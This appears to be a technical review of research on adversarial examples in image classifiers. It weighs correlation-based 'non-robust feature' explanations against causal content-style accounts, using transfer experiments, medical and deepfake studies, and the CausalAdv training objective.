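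Goh measured the leak with ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Because the features are linear, their robustness to an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 can be computed exactly. A linear model that used only these features reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set after training on random targets, and 6.81% after training on fixed targets. The published CIFAR-10 total for random targets is 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The leak looks more serious when compared with 63.3%. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deep robust network might supply better features than a linear one. The fixed-target score is below the 10% expected from guessing, as it should be if the robust features point to the wrong class.

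The original team accepted the objection. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) wrote that leakage was one of the main reasons they built the fixed-target set. They give the example of a feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can change by at most 0.1. Random labels bring the feature's correlation with the label to zero, and an attack can then raise it slightly above zero. With fixed targets, the feature starts out strongly correlated with the original class, and a change of 0.1 cannot reverse that. Goh also found it plausible that fragile features drive most of the fixed-target accuracy. The objection therefore applies to the 63.3% accuracy from random labels but not to the 43.7% from fixed targets.

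In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, giving it a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, unaltered, with its incorrect labels. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to assign digit labels to photographs of clothing. A new network trained only on the clothing with those labels scored 91.04% on real digits. He interprets these results as a form of distillation, in which the labels carry information about the network that produced them, so learning from wrong labels does not require perturbations.

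Engstrom and colleagues replied that they did mean feature distillation, since a new network can only inherit useful features that the old one had. They suggested that a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog", and that a network trained on its labels would then learn that green means frog. This is a fair defence of their own experiment, but a green background is a robust feature and a matter of style. Learning from wrong labels can therefore pass on any kind of feature, and the original result is specific to fragile features only because the perturbation was small and the targets were fixed.

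*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a purely geometric explanation. In this model, natural images lie on a thin sheet. The network's decision boundary runs close to the sheet and bends slightly to pass below the cats and above the images of another class, guacamole. An attack moves each cat down through the boundary, and the cat gets the label "guacamole". A new network trained on these images has to put its boundary above the displaced cats, so the original cats, which are higher still, end up on the correct side. The model does not need to divide features into robust and non-robust ones, though its proponents say that it does not necessarily contradict that division. It also explains why the training works, but is no more informative about causes.

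### What the result implies about causes

The correlation-based explanation should get credit for predicting this result, because Ilyas and colleagues designed the experiment around it and the experiment could have failed. Engstrom and colleagues describe a case in which it would have. If a network gave great weight to a direction unrelated to the classes in natural images, an attacker could still exploit this "bug", but a new network trained on the attacked images would learn a useless rule and do no better than chance on ordinary images.

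The result was already known when the later causal papers were written, so their explanations only had to fit it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a classifier can fit the association between style and label, ignore content, and still do well on test images as long as the association is similar there. Whether their graph allows this is a separate question. Their reading also assumes that the classifier trained on wrong labels used no genuine content, which the experiment does not establish. The labels contradict the shape that a person sees, but the perturbations may have altered fine content, such as the detail along the edge of a hoof.

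*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* argues that explaining adversarial examples by non-robust features is circular if researchers use adversarial examples to identify those features. This objection to the definition has some force, but it does not undermine the fixed-target result, because no definition guarantees that the perturbations will help to classify new images. The paper attributes non-robust features to confounding and adds that they predict the label when the confounders have the same distribution in training and testing.

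In the experiment they do have the same distribution, so it cannot settle the question. Suppose one classifier trains on the content feature b alone and another on the style feature d alone, both from a fixed-target version of the four-feature data. Both learn the correct rule, and on ordinary test data the first scores 97.7% and the second 88%. Either result would count as a success, and nobody could tell from a test accuracy of 43.7% which kind of feature had produced it. If someone set style at random, the first classifier would still score 97.7% and the second would drop to 50%.

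Theory supports the same conclusion. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) try to explain why this kind of training works, assuming a limit on how similar the training images are to one another. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves a version for wide two-layer networks that holds for any data distribution. It shows that the perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalize, and that the new network's predictions agree with those of a network trained on clean, correctly labelled images. This covers distributions in which every useful feature is content and distributions in which every useful feature is style, so if training succeeds in both cases, its success is not evidence for either. However, deep image classifiers are not two-layer networks,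 so the result may not apply to them.

Ilyas and colleagues ran one check outside the original test set, on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%, so the fragile features are evidently not an accident of one set of test images. But the links between style and label are probably similar in the two collections, so this is weak evidence that the features are content.

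A decisive version of the experiment would test fixed-target networks on images in which those links have been deliberately broken. If the fragile features are style, as the causal papers claim, accuracy should fall towards chance. The correlation-based explanation makes no prediction here, and this is one of the few experiments in the dispute that only the causal vocabulary suggests.

### The same experiment on medical images

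*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the random-target experiment on five classification tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images such as tissue samples, X-rays and other scans. For each task, the researchers trained a WRN-16-8 convolutional network, perturbed the images it classified correctly towards random targets with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and trained a new network of the same design on the resulting dataset. They also trained robust networks for comparison. All scores are balanced accuracies, which give each class equal weight.

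The networks trained on perturbed images beat chance on all five tasks. Their accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue samples), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing gives 50%. On unaltered test images, normally trained networks did better than robust ones, with 88.55% against 76.08% on PathMNIST and 82.90% against 72.60% on OctMNIST (retinal scans). Under AutoAttack, the normal networks scored almost zero and the robust ones scored between 57% and 74%.

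The experiment has no fixed-target control, so Goh's objection applies and some of the 59.24% may come from leaked robust features. The objection may not apply to PneumoniaMNIST, which has only two classes. If the target there always differs from the original class, random and fixed targets are the same.

The study's contribution is a test on altered images from MedMNIST-C, which applies noise, blur, contrast changes and compression to the original test sets. The ranking reversed on every task except PneumoniaMNIST. On PathMNIST, normal training scored 24.89% and adversarial training 45.78%; on OctMNIST, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. Networks trained only on the perturbed images mostly fell to just above chance. The researchers conclude that fragile features raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it elsewhere, and that the right choice depends on where a hospital means to use the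 model.

Fragility alone predicts this collapse, because blur and noise erase fine detail whether it comes from the tissue or from the scanner. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the fragile features were spurious. The corruptions also leave the association between style and label unchanged. Images from a different hospital, with other equipment and patients, would come much closer to a new environment in the causal sense. The researchers name independently sourced data as a useful next step, and add that training with augmentation might narrow the gap they found.

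### Ordinary photographs that mislead a network

*Natural Jammers* (October 2026) examines whether fragile features can also do harm when nobody attacks. It compares a standard network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unmodified validation images of ImageNet. In one comparison, both are versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, and the robust one was trained against an ℓ2 budget of 1. Both classify 33,071 images correctly, and both fail on 9,787. Only the standard network is right on 5,002. Only the robust network is right on the remaining 2,140 (4.28%), which the paper calls the Jammed Set. Across 17 robust networks of several designs, this set contains about 3% to 5% of the images.

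The paper concludes that fragile features can actively mislead a model as well as provide shortcuts to the right answer. This does not conflict with the correlation-based explanation, because a useful feature only has to agree with the label on average. Any feature that correlates imperfectly with the label will mislead on some inputs. Feature b, for example, gives the wrong answer for 2.3% of inputs with no attacker present.

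The paper also claims "causal evidence" for a mechanism it calls spectral-spatial locking, in which fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the structure of the particular image. The evidence consists of three ways of editing the images:

- **Filtering.** Removing fine detail with a low-pass filter raises the standard network's accuracy on the Jammed Set from 0% to 31.8%. On the images that both networks had got right, accuracy falls from 100% to 85.1%.
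- **Cropping.** Cutting away the edges and enlarging the centre also restores some correct answers on the Jammed Set. Even a 2% crop takes 738 images out of the set, but it brings 873 new ones in.
- **Grafting.** The researchers combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse structure of an image that both networks classify correctly. The hybrid received the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Putting a jammed image back together from its own two parts preserved the wrong label in 99.9%.

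These interventions support causal claims about how the network's output depends on its input, but they don't show where the fine detail came from. A low-pass filter removes fur texture along with camera noise, and neither the filter nor the graft changes how often a given style appears with a given class. They test how pixels affect the prediction, whereas the causal explanation of adversarial examples is about how the world produces the pixels and the label.

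Part of the recovery may also come from how the images were selected. The standard network is wrong on every jammed image by definition, so any edit that changes its answers can only improve its score there. Filtering corrects its answers on about 680 of the 2,140 jammed images, but introduces errors on about 4,900 of the 33,071 images that both networks had classified correctly. The turnover under a 2% crop looks much like borderline images switching between right and wrong answers. The standard network's average confidence is 52% on jammed images, compared with 66% on images that only it gets right. A good control would be images that one standard network gets wrong and another standard network gets right. If filtering corrected as many of those, the effect would have little to do with robustness.

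The cropping result is the closest to supporting the causal explanation, because the edges of a photograph usually show the surroundings, and the paper suggests that some misleading cues lie there. But if unusual surroundings were the main cause, different networks should have trouble with many of the same photographs. The overlap between the Jammed Sets of different architectures is small, typically less than 15% of the images that appear in either set. Different networks might rely on different parts of the surroundings. Replacing the background of each jammed image while leaving the object untouched would directly test whether the surroundings are responsible, which no filter can do.

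## Transfer between models and between learning tasks

Adversarial examples made to fool one network often fool others too, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can therefore train a substitute and perturb images until they fool it, and many of those images will also fool the original model. Because of transfer, the causal and correlation-based explanations both yield predictions about pairs of models.

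### Shared features and shared mistakes

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because non-robust features belong to the data. Networks trained on separate samples are therefore likely to learn similar features, and a perturbation that flips one of them will mislead every network that relies on it. On this account, two models should share adversarial examples to the extent that they have learned the same non-robust features.

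To test this, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50, in which every perturbed image is labelled as the class after its true one. Each architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images shows how well it learns the fragile features that the ResNet-50 uses. They then trained the same five architectures on ordinary data and counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. The examples transferred more often to the architectures that had learned more from the fixed-target data. Five data points make this a weak test, but the prediction was specific and could have failed.

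*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructed a case in which transfer fails because two models use different features. The researchers trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels so that they had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The product of these pixels identifies the digit, but only the quadratic classifier can use it. After training on the altered images, both classifiers were still vulnerable to small changes, but neither one's adversarial examples fooled the other, because the linear classifier depended on the pen strokes and the quadratic one on the two altered pixels.

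### Adversarial examples that belong to one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushes an image towards a target class for one network while keeping ten other networks of the same design on the correct answer, so it can make little use of anything the eleven networks have in common. Nakkiran tested these examples on newly trained networks and used them to build a fixed-target dataset.

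| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy of fixed-target training, true labels | Accuracy of fixed-target training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

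The new attack works almost as well as PGD on the network it targets but hardly ever works on another. A network trained on its examples learns the visible shapes and so gives ordinary cats the shifted label "deer". In the four-feature example, this is as if one classifier had accidentally given a large weight to a fifth measurement that is pure noise. An attacker can exploit that weight, but other classifiers don't use the measurement, and it contains no information about the classes.

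In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues repeated that their account leaves room for other sources of vulnerability. They also added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of learning against transfer, where it fell on the existing trend line, with almost no learning or transfer. This supports their prediction, but less than an independent data point would, because the attack is designed to avoid whatever other networks of the same kind respond to.

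Nakkiran's second construction is harder for either explanation to account for. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image, whereas stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. The vulnerability comes from fitting the wrong labels, as the data contain no style to confound the label and, on any reasonable reading, no fragile feature.

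### How common are the bugs?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tries to measure how many adversarial examples are of each kind. For each attacked network, the researchers train four more copies from different random starting points and average their outputs. They then compute

JS(copies' output on the original, copies' output on the adversarial version) ÷ typical JS between ordinary images of the two classes

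where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the image, as the copies see it, about as much as swapping a cat for a dog would. A value near 0 means that the copies barely noticed, so the example is a bug of the attacked network.

Two checks support the measure. The first confirms Nakkiran's result. Training on fixed-target examples made to fool only one network gave 7.8% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 33.4% for ordinary PGD examples. The second check applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training the network. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Of the examples made to fool only one network, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

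The table shows the share of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
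| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Under ordinary training with a budget of 1/255, lowering the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share from 64.3% to 23.1%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the share under ordinary training falls more slowly as the budget grows, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255.

Bugs appear to be common even at the usual budget of 8/255. The percentages cover only what PGD finds, and PGD follows the steepest path, which at larger budgets runs through features that all the copies share. Nakkiran's attack avoided those features and still succeeded on 98.6% of images at the same budget. For nearly every image, an attacker can apparently use either bugs or shared features, so removing the fragile features from a network would not by itself make it safe.

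Results with SAM suggest that the weaknesses are separate. SAM sharply reduces the share of bugs, but the smallest perturbation that moves the shared features averages 0.013 per pixel with or without it. Adversarial training raises this average to 0.051.

The measure is also relevant to the weak robustness of networks trained on robustified images, which Li and colleagues attributed partly to something other than the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* finds that at 8/255 fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on such a network are bugs. Most exploit fragile features, which the network evidently learned from images meant to exclude them.

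None of this separates content from style. All the copies trained on the same images, with the same links between style and label, so a shared reliance on either camera noise or hooves would count as a shared feature. Four copies of one design may also share quirks that come from the design rather than the data.

### Robust networks as sources

If shared non-robust features were the only cause of transfer, adversarially trained networks should be poor sources of transferable examples, because they don't use most of those features. In the four-feature example, an attacker who designed examples against the classifier with the highest accuracy under attack would not change b or d, and the ordinary classifier would keep more than 99% of its accuracy.

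Real networks behave differently from the four-feature example. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a large perturbation budget and averaged the results over 32 pairs of source and target networks. Examples from adversarially trained sources lowered the targets' accuracy more than examples from ordinary sources did. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had found the same advantage, though it shrank when the sources were trained against very large perturbations. That paper's explanation is that networks are more alike in their robust features than in their non-robust ones, and that the two kinds are entangled, so disturbing one also disturbs the other. The four-feature example gives the wrong answer here because it treats them as independent measurements.

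*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) is consistent with this. Among variants of two networks fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, those with the strongest preference for simple patterns produced the most transferable examples. Similarity between whole networks is a less precise guide to transfer. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared many convolutional networks using a standard score for how alike their activations are, and found scores between 0.32 and 0.57. A decision tree predicted the success of some transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. Because the score combines robust and fragile features, even a perfect relationship between the score and transfer would not show that fragile features cause transfer.

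### What a change of environment should do

The causal explanation also predicts which differences in training data affect transfer. If models are vulnerable because they associate style with the label, two models trained in environments where that association differs should share fewer adversarial examples, even when the content is the same.

The correlation-based explanation also allows for some fall in transfer, because its definitions refer to a data distribution, and a style feature that predicts "cow" in one environment may predict "camel" in another. The two explanations disagree about how large the fall should be, and the four-feature example can illustrate this. Suppose one classifier is trained on data where style agrees with the label 90% of the time, and another on data where it agrees 10% of the time. Both rely mainly on a and b, and they give c and d small weights of opposite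 sign. On data with style set at random, the second classifier is 99.6% accurate. An attack designed for it lowers its accuracy to 7%, and perturbations designed for the first classifier lower it to 29%. Most of the damage transfers because both classifiers use b.

If the two classifiers used only c and d, a perturbation that fooled the first would push the second towards the correct answer. If they used only a and b, the change of environment would not affect transfer. The fall in transfer is therefore a rough measure of how much of the vulnerability depends on style. The claims in the causal papers imply a large fall, while the correlation-based explanation is compatible with a fall of any size.

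To run this on real images, researchers would need to control the style, for example by pasting cut-out animals onto chosen backgrounds. Since a small perturbation cannot replace a background, the style should also include something faint, such as a fine texture or a camera's noise pattern. In environment A, each class would appear with its own style in 90% of the images. Environment B would use the same animals and the same 90% rate, but with the styles reassigned among the classes. The researchers would attack networks trained on A, using test images with random styles, then compare how often the resulting adversarial examples fool other networks trained on A and networks trained on B. The other A networks should be trained on different photographs than the attacked networks, because otherwise any difference might come from shared training images.

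The wrong labels would also help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a perturbation makes a network from A classify a cow as a camel, and the style of camels in A is the style of horses in B. If the perturbation works by imitating that style, networks from B should tend to classify the image as a horse. If it works through fragile content, they should classify it as a camel or still as a cow.

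This second measurement is useful because transfer could also fall for another reason. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks with too few dimensions to avoid superposition. Each input counted as evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. Between networks that differed in their random starting weights, only 5% of adversarial examples transferred when the inputs varied independently, 33% when the inputs came in correlated pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a circle.

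Their explanation is that a network arranges features that often occur together so that they interfere little with each other. Strong correlations leave few good arrangements, so separately trained networks end up with the same overlaps and the same weak points. Reassigning styles changes which features occur together, so it could change transfer even if no network used style to predict the label. In that case, however, there would be no reason to expect the wrong answers to follow the styles.

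It is unclear how much this mechanism matters in ordinary classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes (a correlation of 0.89), but the networks were only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

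### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, come close to the two-environment design with a study of deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one family of manipulation, such as face swapping or whole-face synthesis, and the fifth combined them. They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images against each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the resulting images on all the other detectors.

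They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack that looks for perturbations that still work after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. The table shows how much transfer between two detectors increases, in percentage points, when they share a property and the other properties are held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Attack that allows for random changes |
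|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Averaged over all pairs of different detectors, 7.21% of examples transferred under AutoAttack and 19.52% under the other attack.

Sharing training data helps transfer, as the correlation-based explanation predicts, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. The distinction between bugs and features is a plausible reason. Perturbations that survive random changes to the image tend to affect other networks too, and these perturbations should depend most on the data. AutoAttack does not have to avoid perturbations that rely on the peculiarities of one design. Mamede and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they did not examine the detectors' features and trained each configuration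 only once.

The study provides less evidence about the causal prediction. Going from swapped faces to synthesised ones changes the content, meaning the evidence that makes a picture fake, along with any accompanying style, so both explanations predict less transfer. A closer test would keep the manipulations the same and vary only an incidental property, such as how often the fakes are more heavily compressed than the real pictures.

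One result counts against the idea that changing the data would remove most of the vulnerability. In this test, an attacker could try examples from every detector that had a different design from the target and had not trained on the target's full set of manipulated images. On average, at least one example fooled the target for 64.48% of the images. This is a best case for the attacker, and some sources had trained on part of the target's data, but it suggests that quite different detectors still share many weaknesses.

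### Features that serve only one learning task

Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should help under any sensible training method. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture. Masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

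They used Ilyas and colleagues' method to build a robust and a non-robust version of each dataset, with supervised networks as the source. They trained a network on each version with each training method, then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations and tested it on ordinary images. Their score, relative usefulness, is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy from using the same training method on the original images.

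On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues had looked only at supervised training, where the two kinds of features seemed about equally useful. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust version scored 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. The robust version scored at least 0.67 with every method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method and "not real features".

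The CIFAR-10 figures don't quite justify calling the features useless. The contrastive score was 0.433, and a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network reached 78.5% accuracy in another of their experiments. If that accuracy applies here, the non-robust images still led to about 34% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

A more basic problem is that the test favours prominent features whatever their cause. A pasture would pass easily, but the fine detail along the edge of a hoof would probably fail. Each non-robust image looks like a randomly chosen picture, with a faint pattern that matches the label. A supervised network can use the labels to learn the pattern. For a network trained to fill in missing patches, representing the pattern would barely reduce the error, because the visible picture accounts for nearly all of it. In the four-feature example, a has 100 times the variance of b,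 and c has 100 times the variance of d. A method that minimises squared reconstruction error and has room for only two features would keep a and c, one of which is content and the other style.

The low scores are therefore evidence that learning non-robust features depends on the training objective. They do not show that these features are spurious in the causal sense, because the experiment does not change the link between style and label.

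The results were similar when Li and colleagues reversed the methods' roles and built non-robust CIFAR-10 images from contrastive networks, starting from random noise. Training on these images gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning, 18.71% with supervised training and 10.09% with masked-image modelling. If poor performance under another method made a feature spurious, contrastive and supervised features would each be spurious by the other method's standard.

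Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when a supervised and a contrastive network were both ResNets. This agrees with the original prediction, because networks with different objectives should learn different fragile features. It also means that shared data are not enough for transfer.

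Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers made the examples. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. Removing the image alterations and an auxiliary layer from the attack lowered accuracy to 59.76%, and an attack that pushed the activations away from their original values lowered it to 33.20%. The researchers accept that the distinction between learning methods is not absolute. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports strong transfer for attacks built on features from contrastive learning and masked-image modelling. Networks trained without labels evidently share some weaknesses with other models, but an attack has to target the right part of the network to exploit them.

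## Adversarial training derived from a content-style graph

The claim that classifiers are vulnerable because they associate style with the label has also led to new defences. One is CausalAdv, which Zhang and colleagues derived from an explicit causal graph in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality* (ICLR 2022). It adds a term for style to adversarial training and improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Whether that gain supports the causal explanation depends on what the graph implies about style and on how the added term affects the network.

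### An attack as an intervention on the perturbation

In the CausalAdv graph, content C and style S are independent causes of the natural image X, and only content causes the label Y. The image, the label and the network's weights θ all cause the perturbation E, because an attacker uses all three to fool a particular network on a particular image. The network's input is X + E. Removing the arrow from the weights to E makes E a black-box attack, while removing the arrow from the image makes it a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on many images.

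Setting the perturbation E to zero is a hard intervention and gives ordinary data. Replacing the rule that generates E with one that picks the most damaging perturbation within the budget is a soft intervention, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting distribution of perturbed images and labels the adversarial distribution. Both interventions leave C, S, X and Y unchanged, so the attacker in this graph does not alter style.

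This describes small perturbations well, but it doesn't directly link the attack to style. Zhang and colleagues link the two through the image, which is a common effect of content and style. Independent causes usually become associated once their common effect is known. Suppose a photographer takes pictures of pale and dark animals in bright and dim light, and coat and light are unrelated across the collection. But among the pictures where the fur comes out mid-grey, every animal in bright light has a dark coat and every animal in dim light has a pale one.

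The paper then splits the probability of a label given an image into a sum over styles:

P(Y | X) = Σ over s of P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

The same formula holds for perturbed images. Small perturbations hardly change style, so Zhang and colleagues treat the first factor as nearly fixed. They attribute the difference between natural and adversarial data to the second factor, the association between label and style given the image. Their claim about the origin of adversarial vulnerability depends on this attribution.

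This step is weak because the formula is true of any variable, so one could just as well sum over content. If content determines the label, P(Y | X, c) is the same with and without an attack, and the attack changes only P(c | X), the probability of the content given the image. On this reading, the attack has made the image misleading evidence about the animal itself. Both decompositions are correct, so neither can be used to identify the origin of the vulnerability.

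### What the graph allows style to do

The following derivation is this report's own. In the CausalAdv graph, S is independent of C, and Y depends only on C and perhaps some noise of its own, so S is independent of Y. Let f be a feature that depends on style alone. Since f is independent of the label and has mean zero under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues,

E[Y · f] = E[Y] · E[f] = 0

Under the content-style graph, a feature that depends only on style has zero usefulness, so any useful feature, robust or not, must depend on content. If the graph is right, this includes the fragile patterns that let networks classify ordinary test images after training on wrong labels.

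In the four-feature example, this graph would make the style features c and d useless even before an attack. The best ordinary classifier would use only the content features a and b, and attacks on those features alone would reduce its accuracy from 99.8% to 14%. The graph also makes landscape and animal independent, so it cannot represent the usual example of spurious correlation, cows and pastures.

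In Zhang and colleagues' graph, a network that ignored content could only guess the label, which contradicts their claim that such a network can still classify test images well. Style and label are associated once the image is given, but the image carries information about the label only through its content.

Style can still matter in a more limited way, as the animal photographs illustrate. Let C be +1 for a pale coat and −1 for a dark one, let S be +1 for bright light and −1 for dim, and let the label equal C. The brightness of the fur is x = C + S, and a faint trace of the lighting elsewhere in the picture is z = 0.1S. A classifier that uses only x is right 75% of the time, because x is zero in half the pictures and gives no information about the label there. A classifier that uses both measurements can compute x − 10z, which equals C. The trace z has zero usefulness but gets a large weight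 because it corrects for the light. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 can shift x − 10z by 2.2, for example from 1 to −1.2, which is enough to fool the classifier every time.

The graph therefore allows an attacker to exploit a style measurement. But the fragile feature with positive usefulness is the combination x − 10z, which carries information about content. It meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, and the correlation-based explanation already covers it. It also would not be a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because correcting for the light is the right way to judge a coat's colour.

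Style alone cannot predict the label in this graph. It could if the graph also had an arrow from content to style, which von Kügelgen and colleagues allow, or a common cause of the two, as in the four-feature example. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* assumes a confounder, but Zhang and colleagues call this a strong assumption and present their own as more general.

Some evidence from photographs suggests that style and label are not independent. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* took 50 images from each ImageNet class, removed the backgrounds with a segmentation model and measured how much accuracy fell. Many classes lost accuracy, including with robust models, while others lost little or gained. If backgrounds count as style, the losses suggest that style often predicts the label. They don't prove it, because a cut-out object also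 looks unnatural, and a background might help in the same way as the lighting above.

### A graph in which style affects the label

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, whose method is called CausalIB, uses a graph without this difficulty. Style is a common cause of the image X and of Y, and the image also has an arrow to Y. In its linear version,

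x = w_sx · s + u_x
y = w_xy · x + w_sy · s + u_y

where the w's are the strengths of the arrows and the u's are independent remainders. The covariance of style and y is (w_sx · w_xy + w_sy) times the variance of s, which is generally different from zero. A feature that depends on style alone can therefore be useful here, and if it is also fragile, it is a useful non-robust feature.

The graph includes an arrow from style to Y that bypasses the image. The paper describes Y as the prediction, but a network receives only the image, so style can affect its prediction only through the image. If Y is instead the true label, the arrow implies that grass helps make an animal a cow. Replacing the arrow with a common cause of style and label would avoid both problems.

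CausalIB also assumes that style is non-robust and content is robust. This rules out features like b and c, the two on which the causal and correlation-based explanations disagree, so its CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about the dispute. With AlexNet, a small network, it kept 35.89% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 22.81% for a similar method without the causal term and 61.20% for adversarial training. The paper acknowledges the gap to adversarial training and lists its linear model as a shortcoming because neural networks are highly non-linear.

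### From the graph to a training loss

CausalAdv aims to make labels relate to perturbed images as they relate to natural ones, both overall and within each style. Zhang and colleagues write this as the minimization of

d(P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X̃)) + λ · E over s of d(P(Y | X, s), P_θ(Y | X̃, s))

Here X̃ is the perturbed image, d measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the style term. P_θ is the adversarial distribution, which depends on the network's weights because the attack does.

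Nobody can compute these distances directly, so the paper replaces them in several steps:

1. It takes d to be total variation distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between the natural and adversarial distributions is then at most the sum of their distances from the classifier's own predictions.
2. Pinsker's inequality bounds each of these distances by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions.
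3. The paper drops the square root and minimises the KL divergences themselves, which in practice means minimising the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

The third step, which drops the square root, is a convenience. Keeping the square root lowers accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.44% to 52.98%, which removes more than half of the 2.5-point gain over ordinary adversarial training. Under a different attack, the version with the square root does slightly better.

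The result is the following training objective, where CE is the cross-entropy and δ the adversarial perturbation:

min E[ CE(h(x + δ), y) + γ · CE(h(x), y) + λ · ( CE(g(s(x + δ)), y) + β · CE(g(s(x)), y) ) ]

The network h classifies the image as usual. A second classifier g predicts the label from s(x), an estimate of the image's style, and shares most of its network with h. The first two terms train h on perturbed and natural images, and the terms in the inner brackets do the same for g. β is 1 in all experiments.

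If λ and γ are both zero, only the first term remains, which is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The paper notes this and calls the version with γ = 0 and λ > 0 CausalAdv-M.

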